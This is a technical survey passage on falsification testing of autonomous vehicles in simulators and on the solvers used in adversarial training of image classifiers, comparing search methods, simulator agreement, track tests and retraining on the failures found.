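Even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, a counterexample may depend on one exact setting. In the pedestrian example, the Halton sequence found a marginal collision at a gap of 33.3 m. The collision disappears if the gap is 10 cm longer, because the car then passes behind the pedestrian, or if the brakes are 5% stronger than the simulator assumes. The counterexample from the annealing table, at a fog density of 0.96 and a gap of 32 m, still ends in a collision with either change.

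A tester can measure this by simulating settings around the counterexample. When the gap varies by up to 1 m each way and the fog by up to 0.02, about half the settings around the Halton counterexample and all of those around the annealing one end in a collision. A search that stops at its first negative score will often stop near the edge of the failure region, where the Halton counterexample lies. That counterexample is still worth keeping, since the surrounding runs show which way to change the settings to reach a collision that doesn't depend on a difference of a few centimetres.

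Next, someone has to watch the recording. Two members of Amini's team watched ten reruns of each of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. In one test, the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground, a clear simulator fault. In 11 tests, a vehicle behaved abnormally without breaking the laws of physics, for example by turning in circles. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some and narrowly missing it in others. The team would exclude only the physically impossible runs, because the others may reveal a real weakness in the driving software.

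Some faults don't show on video. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in the scene. A run can therefore differ from the specified scenario without any error message. Rong and colleagues check that the intended interaction took place, which would catch some of these cases. They also watch for background vehicles that crash into one another, or into one of the vehicles under study, before the interaction can happen.

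A tester also has to check whether the system was at fault, because a raw count of collisions can mislead. Borg and colleagues' warning system, PeVi, alerts the driver to a pedestrian but never brakes. In one simulator, 396 of the 400 scenarios the search produced ended in a collision. PeVi had detected the pedestrian in 171 of the 400, so only the other 229 counted as violations of its requirement. This count is still generous to PeVi, because a warning that arrives too late to help also counts as a detection. To judge whether a better driver could have avoided the collision, the tester has to apply the fairness rules and expert drivers described earlier, if the search didn't already use them.

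### Trying a second simulator

A failure can pass all these checks and still appear in only one simulator. Borg and colleagues tested this by moving scenarios between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a deliberately simple scene, a straight road with no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. They ran an evolutionary search 40 times in each simulator, which gave 400 scenarios, and then replayed all of them in the other simulator.

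| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer near misses because the car and the pedestrian stayed further apart. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. PeVi also missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC in 38 scenarios where it had detected them in PreScan. When scenarios were replayed from Pro-SiVIC in PreScan, PeVi's detections never changed, and all 24 violations that did not recur disappeared because the distances changed. Replaying scenarios in only one direction would therefore have given a very different picture of how well the simulators agree.

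The two programs model movement and sensors differently, and even this bare scene could not be made identical in both. PreScan's pedestrian was a man running with swinging arms, while Pro-SiVIC had a woman in different clothes with a sprinter's gait, and mountains that hid the horizon. Borg and colleagues could not say how much each difference contributed. Some scores agreed more closely between the programs than others. The pedestrian's smallest distance to PeVi's warning zone differed by at most a metre in almost nine out of ten scenarios, but the time to collision often differed by more than 3.5 s.

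An engineer would also have drawn different conclusions about PeVi from the two sets of results. PreScan's violations mostly involved a fast car, while Pro-SiVIC's depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. In both sets, however, every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was a violation. The products date from 2018 and 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current simulators.

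Some researchers check failures by looking for agreement between simulators. *Two is better than one* (2024) reports a failure only when two simulators agree on it. Together, they predicted the failures of a digital twin, a simulation built to mirror a physical vehicle, better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) relies on the same intuition, that a result is less likely to be flaky when simulators agree on it.

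However, keeping only the failures that both simulators agree on can discard real ones. If only one simulator models headlight glare, for example, the rule will discard any failure caused by glare. It would keep 78 of PreScan's violations and drop 151, with no evidence about which of the 151 would happen on a road. The rule suits a tester with more failures than anyone has time to examine. When a failure is rare and severe, disagreement between the simulators is a reason to investigate further.

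### Combining cheap and expensive runs

Replaying every scenario in a second detailed simulator at least doubles the computation needed for testing. *Multi-fidelity* testing pairs a detailed simulator with a simple, fast one and chooses which to use for each scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice with a learned model that predicts whether the two simulators will give the same pass-or-fail result, whereas the surrogates in earlier sections predict how the car will perform.

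Before the search, SimFusion runs a set of scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator and labels each one "agree" or "disagree". It trains a standard classifier on these labels to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario parameters. During an evolutionary search, it runs each new scenario in the fast simulator if this probability exceeds 0.8 and in the detailed one otherwise. Sorokin and colleagues then replay the failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one and count only those that recur.

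The experiments tested two driving programs. Autoware Mini, which also drives a research car in Estonia, faced a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a busy highway. The fast simulators supplied the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data, and a run took between a quarter and just over half the time of a detailed run. The table gives confirmed failures per search, averaged over six searches with equal time. The surrogate method predicts the scores themselves and skips the detailed run when its confidence is high.

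| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and used 31% fewer detailed runs (3,085 instead of 4,500). The time limits exclude the replays that confirmed the failures, so the real saving is somewhat smaller.

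The learned model's contribution is less clear. Sorokin and colleagues also tried choosing the simulator at random, and SimFusion found 17% more failures than this with Autoware and 22% more with FrenetiX. Without these gains, it would still have found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from mixing the simulators, although the paper attributes it to the model. Speed explains only part of the advantage. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion ran 410 tests per search compared with 360 for the detailed simulator alone, but 60% of its tests were failures compared with 20%.

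The fast simulators were unreliable on their own. Their results matched those of the detailed simulators on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones, but nearly all the matches were safe runs. Fewer than one in ten of the failures they reported also occurred in the detailed simulators. Sorokin and colleagues write that most disagreements were failures the fast simulators had missed, but their precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common.

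As with surrogate refinement, the search never replays a scenario in the detailed simulator if it passed in the fast one. Sorokin and colleagues re-ran a sample of these passing scenarios in the detailed simulator, and 20% failed for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence that the car is safe in that scenario.

Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours for Autoware. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 s to 62 s, still well below the surrogate method's 99 s. A tester who plans only one three-hour search would gain nothing from SimFusion. The search and data collection together take 10.4 hours, and in that time the detailed simulator alone would find about 264 failures in the pedestrian scenario at its measured rate, compared with SimFusion's 247.

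### On the test track

Only a physical test shows whether a simulated failure also happens to a real car, and few teams have published such a comparison. In 2020 the developers of Scenic and VerifAI built a virtual copy of the GoMentum test track in Concord, California, in a driving simulator. They searched for failures in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses in front of an autonomous car, then repeated some of the simulated cases on the real track. The car was a Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo driving software, and a machine moved a pedestrian dummy along the simulated path.

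Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision with the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If the samples were that small, the true share of simulated failures that also occur on the track could be between about 25% and 90%. Still, unsafe track runs were much more common among the cases that were unsafe in simulation, which is what a team needs when it can do only a few dozen track runs.

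The car and the dummy followed broadly the same paths as in simulation, but the smallest distance between them differed. Some of the variation came from the driving software, which behaved differently even when the team repeated a simulation. The hardware also adds errors. In the pedestrian example, starting the dummy 0.1 s early has the same effect as making the gap 1.5 m longer, which is enough to turn the marginal Halton collision into a safe pass. A single track run that passes is therefore poor evidence against a simulated failure close to the limit. Testers should choose track cases from well inside the failing region and record the dummy's actual timing so that they can simulate the run again as it happened.

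### What regulators ask of a simulator

Safety standards and regulators accept simulation as evidence, so manufacturers also have to justify the simulator. Borg and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 21448, then the draft standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, recognized simulation as one of the main ways to validate a self-driving car.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers that rely on virtual tests to submit a *credibility assessment* of all the software involved. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. UN guidelines on validating automated driving contain a similar framework.

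Falsification makes such an assessment harder because a manufacturer typically compares simulated and physical tests in conditions it can safely stage, while the search moves toward scenarios with the lowest scores. These may involve thick fog, worn tyres or a pedestrian two metres from the bumper, and a simulator that matches fifty braking tests on a dry track may be inaccurate in all three. One remedy is to use the search to choose some of the physical tests, as the GoMentum team did, so that the comparison covers the region where the failures are.

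### Why an adversarial image needs fewer checks

In adversarial training, the inner solver runs the network itself instead of a simulator, so when it finds an altered image that the network misclassifies, the real model has already failed. Two quick checks are still needed to confirm that the change lies within the perturbation set and that the original label is still right. Rounding can also cause an error, as it did with a throttle angle in the ARCH competition. The solver works with continuous pixel values, and saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds each one to one of 256 levels, which can undo a marginal misclassification.

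Realism also matters when an altered image is supposed to represent something in the world. A fog filter needs the distance to every object in the picture, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. A filter that estimates these distances badly can fog a car 10 m away as heavily as a house at 100 m. The network may misclassify the resulting image but never make that mistake in real fog.

The pedestrian example has the same weakness. Its sighting distance of $60 - 45w$ metres is an assumption, and every collision that happens only in fog depends on it. At a fog density of 0.9 the formula gives 19.5 m, which is too short to stop in. If drivers in such fog could in fact see 25 m, the car would stop in time for any gap longer than 23.6 m, and none of the fog-only collisions at that density would happen. The clear-air collisions would remain, though they also depend on assumptions, about reaction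 time and braking strength.

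## Choosing a search method when the search sits inside training

A tester can stop searching after one confirmed counterexample, but a trainer needs a new worst case for every example on every pass through the data. Testers and trainers use different search methods because the number of searches and the compute needed for each evaluation differ so much.

### What each search costs

Adversarial training on a million images, with 90 passes through them and 10 gradient steps per image in each pass, takes 1,000,000 × 90 × 10 = 900 million inner-solver steps. Each step runs the network forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute its gradient. This is feasible because a processor can handle many images at once. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network with 36 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 for training, in about 2.5 hours on 32 cores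 of Google's machine-learning processors. Their solver took 200 million steps in that time, about 700 per second on each core.

A simulator that needs 30 s per run would complete 9,600 runs in 2.5 hours on 32 machines. A falsification search with the ARCH competition's budget of 1,500 simulations would take 12.5 hours on one machine, which is acceptable for an overnight test of each new software version.

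If the same simulator runs inside a training loop, with 100,000 traffic scenes, 10 passes through them and only 10 simulations per scene on each pass, training requires 10 million simulations. They take 300 million seconds, or about nine and a half years on one machine. A thousand machines would finish in three and a half days, but each scene would still get only 10 simulations per pass, compared with up to 1,500 in a single falsification search.

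The time an evaluation takes also limits how long a method can reasonably spend choosing the next one. If Bayesian optimization takes one second to choose the next setting, it adds about 3% to a 30 s simulation. Adding that second to a 1.4 ms gradient step, the time per step in Rebuffi and colleagues' training, would make the step about 700 times as slow.

### Solvers that fit inside a training step

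*Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes projected gradient descent as a widely used solver. In symbols, each of its steps is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{proj}_S\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(\theta, z+\delta_k, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\text{proj}_S$ moves a point back into $S$. Suppose each pixel value may change by at most 8 levels out of 255 and the step is 2 levels. A pixel that starts at +3 and whose gradient stays positive moves to +5, then +7, then +9, which the projection cuts back to +8. The older *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step of the full 8 levels.

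When a few numbers, such as a rotation angle and a shift, fully describe the change to an input, two simpler search methods are practical. *Worst-of-$k$* draws $k$ random changes, runs the network on each and trains on the one with the highest loss. *Grid search* tries every combination of a few values per parameter.

The table counts the network passes per image in one training update. The last column assumes that forward and backward passes take equally long.

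| Inner solver | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 gradient steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 gradient steps | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Grid of 775 points | 775 | 1 | 388 |

Random draws take little compute because the solver needs only forward passes. Ten draws take slightly less compute than five gradient steps, so the choice between them depends on which finds the harder example.

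### Ten random guesses against 200 gradient steps

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared such solvers on image rotations and translations. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of about 10% of the image's width, or 3 pixels for the smaller images. Three numbers (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift) describe each transformation. The transformation is differentiable, so gradient search is possible.

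The gradient attack took 200 steps from a random start. The grid had 5 values for each direction of shift and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. The table shows how often ordinarily trained networks still gave the correct label on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
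| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets, with about a fortieth of the computation. On CIFAR-10, a tester relying on the gradient attack would have concluded that the network classified 63% of images correctly under any allowed rotation and shift, when the true figure was below 3%.

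Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual images and found many low peaks. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stays there. The angles that fool a network don't form a single range, so an image may be correctly classified at 10° and 17° but misclassified at 14°. When Mądry and colleagues restarted gradient searches over pixel changes, the results suggested that the starting point hardly matters, so a single search works well enough. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that low peaks are a greater obstacle when there are few parameters, as with angle and shift.

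A full grid search was far too slow for training, so the adversarial training used the worst of 10 random draws. The table compares this with ordinary training and with training on one random rotation and shift per image, the usual form of data augmentation. It shows accuracy on unchanged images and on images under the grid attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, grid |
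|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random draw | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, training on one random draw per image barely improved accuracy against the grid and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 10 percentage points. Training on the worst of 10 draws raised accuracy against the grid by 21 points without lowering it on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, random draws alone produced most of the gain.

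They also tested a CIFAR-10 network given standard adversarial training on pixel changes. It classified 6.0% of the images correctly under the grid attack, so robustness to small pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotation.

### What later work found on few-parameter sets

Engstrom and colleagues expected a more reliable solver to improve training further. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested part of this on the same rotations and shifts. They confirmed that the grid was the strongest attack and found that a finer grid of 7,500 points lowered accuracy only slightly more. Drawing 20 random changes in training instead of 10 added little robustness.

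They also added a loss penalty that grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. The first penalty in the table compares the predicted probabilities, and the second compares the raw scores from which the network computes them. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the grid attack. A dash marks a combination outside their main comparison.

| Inner solver | No penalty | Probability penalty | Raw-score penalty |
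|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.3% | 73.2% | – |
| Worst of 10 | 71.2% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| 5 gradient steps | – | – | 77.8% |

Training on a single random draw with the penalty beat training on the worst of 10 draws without it, and took a fraction of the computation. In this setting, the choice of loss mattered at least as much as the choice of solver.

The last row is more surprising. Gradient search is the weakest attack on a finished network, yet as an inner solver it trained a slightly more robust network than the worst of 10 did. An attack on a finished network fails if it misses the one angle that fools the network, but training only needs examples that are hard enough to learn from. The search also starts from a new random point on each pass, so over many passes it climbs many different peaks in the loss. This explanation is plausible, though the accuracies alone don't prove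 it.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) widened the set from three parameters to six, adding scaling and cropping while still allowing gradient search.

When the search is over camera position, the solver also has to generate the images. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) searched over three rotations and three shifts of the camera around 3D objects. Its renderer is a neural network that learns an object's appearance from pictures taken at different angles. The renderer is differentiable, but passing gradients through a whole image took too much memory, so the researchers treated it as a black box and estimated the gradient from samples.

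The solver draws 100 viewpoints from a normal distribution centred on the current viewpoint, renders each and records the classifier's loss. It then moves the centre towards the viewpoints with high loss. This method is in the same family as CMA-ES. Ruan and colleagues used a mixture of 15 normal distributions per object so that the solver could cover several high-loss viewpoints at once.

Fifty such iterations for each of 900 training objects on each of 60 passes would take 270 million renderings. Ruan and colleagues used three shortcuts:

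- They ran the full 50 iterations only on the first pass.
- On later passes they updated one randomly chosen object in each of the 100 categories and ran 10 iterations from its previous solution.
- Half the time, an object borrowed the solution of another object in its category, because bad viewpoints for one sofa are usually bad for other sofas too.

The first two shortcuts reduce the total to about 10.4 million renderings. That is close to the number of simulations in the nine-and-a-half-year example, so the method still depends on a fast renderer.

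Here guided search was clearly better than random search. It fooled ResNet-50, a standard network, in 92% of cases, compared with 64% for random search. For Swin-B, a more robust network, the figures were about 70% and 20%. Random search does well on rotations because many images fail at a sizeable share of angles. Guidance helps more as that share shrinks.

The guided solver also worked better than random viewpoints in training. Against the guided attack, ResNet-50 classified 9% of the images correctly after ordinary training, 34% after training on random viewpoints and 60% after training with the guided solver. The gains on real video frames were much smaller, 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points across five kinds of object.

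### The two searches side by side

The table sets falsification against the two forms of adversarial training. The entries are typical values, and individual studies depart from them.

| | Falsification | Adversarial training on pixel changes | Adversarial training on rotations or viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | First failure | Highest loss for each image | Highest loss for each image |
| System | Fixed during the search | Changes after every update | Changes after every update |
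| Cost per evaluation | Seconds to an hour | About a millisecond | Milliseconds, more with a renderer |
| Parameters | 2 to several hundred | 3,072 for a small colour image | 3 to 6 |
| Gradients | Usually none | Exact and useful | Exact for rotations but often misleading, estimated for viewpoints |
| Budget | Up to 1,500 runs | About 10 steps per image on each pass | 10 random draws or 5 steps per image on each pass |
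| Stopping rule | First counterexample or end of budget | Fixed number of steps | Fixed number of draws or steps |
| How a weak solver shows | The search finds nothing and the system looks safe | The network resists the training attack and fails against a stronger one | The network resists the training attack and fails against a grid |

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes how the solver in adversarial training always attacks the current model, so a mistake in one search affects only one update. A falsifier's mistake can last for the whole life of a software version. A trainer can therefore use a crude solver that a tester should not trust.

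### What falsification can offer adversarial training

Training already uses global search when few parameters describe the change to an image. Taking the worst of 10 random draws is a very small global search, and Ruan and colleagues' mixture of bell curves is a larger one. Both produced more robust networks than training with one random change per image. Searching several bad regions instead of one had a modest extra benefit. ResNet-50 trained with the mixture had 60% accuracy against an attack that uses a single bell curve, compared with 55% when trained with that attack itself. Neither method would transfer easily to pixel changes, where gradients work well and thousands of parameters make random draws ineffective.

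Surrogate models reduce the number of evaluations needed, but evaluating an image classifier is so fast that fitting the surrogate would take longer than the passes it replaces. Surrogates look more promising when each evaluation requires rendering. Ruan and colleagues use 1,000 renderings for each update of one object, to search six parameters. Bayesian optimization normally works well with six parameters and might need far fewer evaluations.

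A surrogate of the network's loss goes out of date as the network trains. But in Ruan and colleagues' training, bad viewpoints move slowly, which would help a surrogate. An object waits nine passes on average between updates, and its old solutions remain hard enough to train on. Ruan and colleagues also found that varied viewpoints mattered for training, and it remains an open question whether a surrogate search would find viewpoints as varied as theirs.

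A requirement on the whole vehicle could also replace the label. In the pedestrian example, the car needs 23.6 m to stop. Suppose the pedestrian steps out when the car is 50 m away, and the camera delivers ten frames a second, so the car moves 1.5 m between frames. The detector could miss the pedestrian in the first 17 frames and the car would still stop in time if the detector succeeded in the 18th, at 24.5 m. Minimizing the loss on labels gives each of the first 17 frames as much weight as the 18th, which decides whether the car stops in time.

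The full remedy is to score a closed-loop run, but that would again take the nine and a half years. A trainer could instead weight each frame's loss by how much a miss at that distance would reduce the safety margin, which requires no extra computation per step. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists making attack algorithms account for the rest of the control loop as future work. KING comes closer to this because its failures are collisions.

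Falsification also has a measure that adversarial training normally ignores, the falsifying volume, which is the share of the parameter space that causes failures. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training misclassified 39% of randomly rotated and shifted images, while 97% of images had at least one rotation and shift that fooled it. After training on the worst of 10 random rotations and shifts of each image, these figures fell to 8% and 31%. A trainer who saw only the worst-case figures would underestimate how rare the remaining failures had become.

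The failing share also determines how often a random solver succeeds. If a share $p$ of the allowed changes fools the network on a given image, the probability that ten random draws include at least one such change is $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which is 89% for $p = 0.2$, 40% for $p = 0.05$ and 10% for $p = 0.01$. Engstrom and colleagues measured this share for each image on a grid of changes. For most images only a few changes caused an error, but a significant minority failed on a fifth of the grid or more. Ten draws are therefore more than some images need and too few for others.

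An image that is never misclassified in ten draws probably fails on only a small share of possible draws, so a trainer can use the existing draws to identify the hard-to-fool images. The trainer could then give those images more draws and the rest fewer. This would add only bookkeeping, but whether it improves the finished network would need testing, since training on images that rarely fail may also help the network less.

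### What adversarial machine learning can offer falsification

Approximate gradients are the best-tested technique to carry over from adversarial training. KING, which computes them through the vehicles' motion, found more collisions than the black-box methods in the same amount of time. Gradients estimated from extra simulation runs are less promising. Ruan and colleagues' estimate works with 6 parameters and 100 evaluations per step, but a budget of 1,500 runs would allow only 15 such steps. Bandit-TD, which also estimates gradients from extra runs, did poorly in the KING comparison, where the search covered at least 160 parameters.

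Jain and colleagues applied standard adversarial attacks to scene parameters, such as an object's rotation, by passing the gradient through a differentiable renderer. They attacked the image classifier VGG-16, which classified 98.6% of unaltered images correctly.

| Search method | Accuracy of VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| Best gradient attack | 48.5% |
| Weakest gradient attack | 65.7% |
| Random sampling, rotations up to 43° | 58.2% |
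| Random sampling, rotations up to 17° | 83.0% |
| Halton sequence, rotations up to 43° | 27.4% |
| Halton sequence, rotations up to 17° | 75.7% |

The Halton sequence with the wide range did the most damage, but Jain and colleagues report that it needed five times as many trials to find an effective counterexample. The extra trials add little time for a classifier that evaluates an image in milliseconds, but for a driving simulator they could turn one night of testing into five. The table also shows that the range of rotations made more difference than the choice between random sampling and the Halton sequence.

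Restarts are routine in attacks on classifiers, and falsification could use them without new software. On the ARCH requirement CCx, three of ATheNA's ten searches succeeded. They took 47 simulations on average, so none can have needed more than about 140. The other seven ran to the full 1,500.

If the tool had restarted from a new random point after every 150 simulations without finding a failure, each attempt would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.3 on these figures. Ten attempts would fit into the budget, so the search would have succeeded about 97% of the time. The expected total would have fallen from about 3,550 simulations to $47 + \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 150 \approx 400$, compared with 1,400 for random sampling. This estimate is based on only three successes, and the gain would be smaller if the annealing schedule depends on the length of the budget. Testers can calculate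 the same trade-off from the logs of their own searches.

Reusing earlier solutions saves even more when the system changes only a little between searches. Ruan and colleagues cut the solver's iterations from 50 to 10 by starting from the previous solution. In falsification, the system changes with each software release, and Corso's thesis addresses this case. Rerunning stored counterexamples first is a simpler form of reuse than the thesis proposes. A hundred of them take 50 minutes at 30 s each, compared with 12.5 hours for a new search.

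However, passing the old counterexamples is weak evidence that a system has improved. Jain and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on counterexamples from one of their gradient attacks. The retrained network got 93.6% right on examples that the attack had generated against the original network, but only 79.7% when they ran the same attack again on the retrained network. Stored counterexamples are therefore useful as a quick first check and as starting points for a new search, which is still necessary.

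An attacker without access to a network can attack a *substitute* model and hope that the result also fools the target. Jain and colleagues' examples transferred in this way. Those from the best gradient attack on VGG-16 cut that network's accuracy to 48.5% and cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50, which was not used in the search, to 58.8%. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes newer attacks that also sample random points near the current one, which leads them to broad regions of high loss. The paper's own method uses the previous gradient to set the direction of each sample and chooses the step size at random. Broad regions should suit falsification too, because a small change to the scenario can remove a failure found at the edge of a failing region.

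Falsification with substitutes has had mixed results. NNFal needed very few simulations on a car-following requirement, while Seyam and colleagues' attacks also worked on the real planners in only a little over half of the scenes. In both cases the researchers built the substitute to imitate the system under test.

Transfer between unmatched systems looks much worse. The generator that Wu and colleagues presented in September 2026 mainly found failures of the one driving policy it had trained against. They list this as a limitation but give no figures, so the size of the drop on other policies is unknown.

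The difference from Jain and colleagues' classifiers may come from how similar the systems are. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 learned the same task from the same images, so they probably share weaknesses. Wu and colleagues' policies include two sets of hand-written rules and three learned drivers with different penalties for collisions. Closed-loop drift may also contribute, because a small difference in timing can prevent a crash.

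The practice most worth borrowing from adversarial training is testing a defence with a stronger attack than the one it trained against. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their networks with 10 attack steps per image, then evaluated them with three attacks in sequence. Two of them each used 5 restarts of 100 steps, and the other used 10 restarts of 200 steps, so an image that survives all three has faced at least 3,000 steps.

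Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, showed what can happen without this habit. They tested published networks for labelling every pixel of a street scene, which their developers had presented as robust. The training had used 3-step attacks, on batches that were half ordinary images. Attacks with many more steps, including some that target the network's internal layers, showed that the networks were not robust at all. Halmosi and Jelasity attributed the earlier results to *gradient obfuscation*, in which a network's gradients become uninformative, so a gradient attack fails even though damaging changes exist. The plateau in the pedestrian example has the same effect on a search that follows the score.

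They scored each test image by its worst result across all the attacks, so a network had to withstand every one of them. A falsification team can apply the same rule after changing a car in response to a failure. Rerunning only the search that found the failure would mostly test whether the car has learned to beat that search. A better test would use several methods, for example ten searches each with random sampling, CMA-ES and a gradient method. At 12.5 hours per search, the 30 searches would take almost 16 days on one machine, or about a day on 16 machines. That is a lot of computing for a single change, but far less than the nine and a half years that a simulator would need inside the training loop.

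## Retraining on the failures found

If a confirmed failure comes from a learned component, such as a detector or a driving policy, developers can add it to the training data and train again. They want the system to handle similar situations that nobody has simulated yet, and a single round of retraining rarely achieves that. The work usually forms a loop:

1. Search the scenario space for failures of the current system.
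2. Check each failure and discard those that come from the simulator.
3. Work out what the system should have done.
4. Mix the failures with ordinary training data.
5. Retrain.
6. Search the whole space again, starting afresh, against the retrained system.

Working out the correct behaviour is often the hardest step. For a detector, the label can be generated automatically, because the program that placed a car in the picture also set the car's position. For a driving policy, an expert has to demonstrate a better drive through the same scenario. Hanselmann and colleagues used a rule-based expert for this when they fine-tuned a planner on KING's scenarios. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration, but some way of driving must earn a higher reward than the others.

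The pedestrian example shows why the new search has to cover the whole space. Suppose a search in clear air finds the collision at a gap of 20 m, and retraining teaches the car to drive past parked vans at 11 m/s instead of 15. The car now needs only 14.1 m to stop, so it passes the stored test. But at a gap of 10 m, the old car was past the crossing point before the pedestrian got there, while the slower car arrives after 0.98 s and hits the pedestrian at 7.6 m/s. Collisions now happen at gaps from 8.5 to 14.1 m, compared with 11.7 to 23.4 m before. This range is half as wide, but the collisions below 11.7 m are new, and rerunning old failures would not reveal them.

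### Failures that go stale

The inner solver of adversarial training attacks the current network at every update. In the retraining loop, developers instead collect a batch of failures and train on it for many passes while the system changes. After a few passes the system may handle most of the batch, so further passes improve it little. The changed weights may also have introduced failures that the batch doesn't contain.

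Jain and colleagues retrained their classifier on a batch of failures collected only once, and it did much better on stored failures than against a new attack. Developers can address this by repeating the loop of searching and retraining, which keeps each search thorough but leaves the failures fixed within a round, or by replacing the search with an approximation fast enough to run during training.

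### A detector, its failures and their error table

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran the loop on squeezeDet, a small neural network that finds cars in road images. Their image generator pasted one to three cars onto a road photograph, choosing from 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. Fourteen numbers, including the cars' positions, the brightness and the contrast, determined each picture. For each background, a person had marked where a car could stand and how large it should look at the near and far ends of that area.

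A picture counted as a failure if the detector's *precision* (the share of its reported cars that are real) or *recall* (the share of real cars that it reports) fell below 75%. After training on 1,500 random pictures, the detector reached 98% on both measures, but about 1% of further random pictures were failures.

They then collected 1,500 failures with each of four sampling methods and put half into the training set and half into a test set. The cross-entropy method, one of the four, shifts its sampling towards settings that have already caused errors. For comparison, they tried standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training pictures. The table gives precision and recall on failures that the detectors had not trained on.

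| Added to the training set | On random-sampling failures | On cross-entropy failures | On a mix from all four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% / 74% | 37% / 49% | 64% / 76% |
| Standard augmentation | 69% / 81% | 39% / 51% | 70% / 81% |
| Random-sampling failures | 76% / 87% | 59% / 72% | 77% / 88% |
| Halton failures | 79% / 87% | 56% / 67% | 80% / 88% |
| Cross-entropy failures | 78% / 78% | 61% / 70% | 78% / 79% |
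| Random failures, kept well apart | 75% / 86% | 61% / 72% | 77% / 88% |

Every set of failures gave higher precision than standard augmentation. Failures from the cross-entropy method, the most targeted of the four, raised recall least on the mix, and Dreossi and colleagues credit the Halton sequence's good results to the variety of its pictures. Part of the gain may come from the extra pictures and not from their being failures, because the added failures were new pictures from the same generator as the test sets, whereas standard augmentation only altered old ones. Adding 750 ordinary random pictures would have settled this, but that comparison is missing.

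To find out what the failures had in common, the researchers recorded them in an *error table*, with one row per failure and columns for features such as car model, road type, brightness and position. For features without an order, such as car model, they counted which combinations occurred most often. Among 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They took this to mean that the model misses white cars driving away on forest roads, a description an engineer can act on. The count alone is weak evidence, though, because a combination may be frequent among the failures only because it is common among all the pictures tested.

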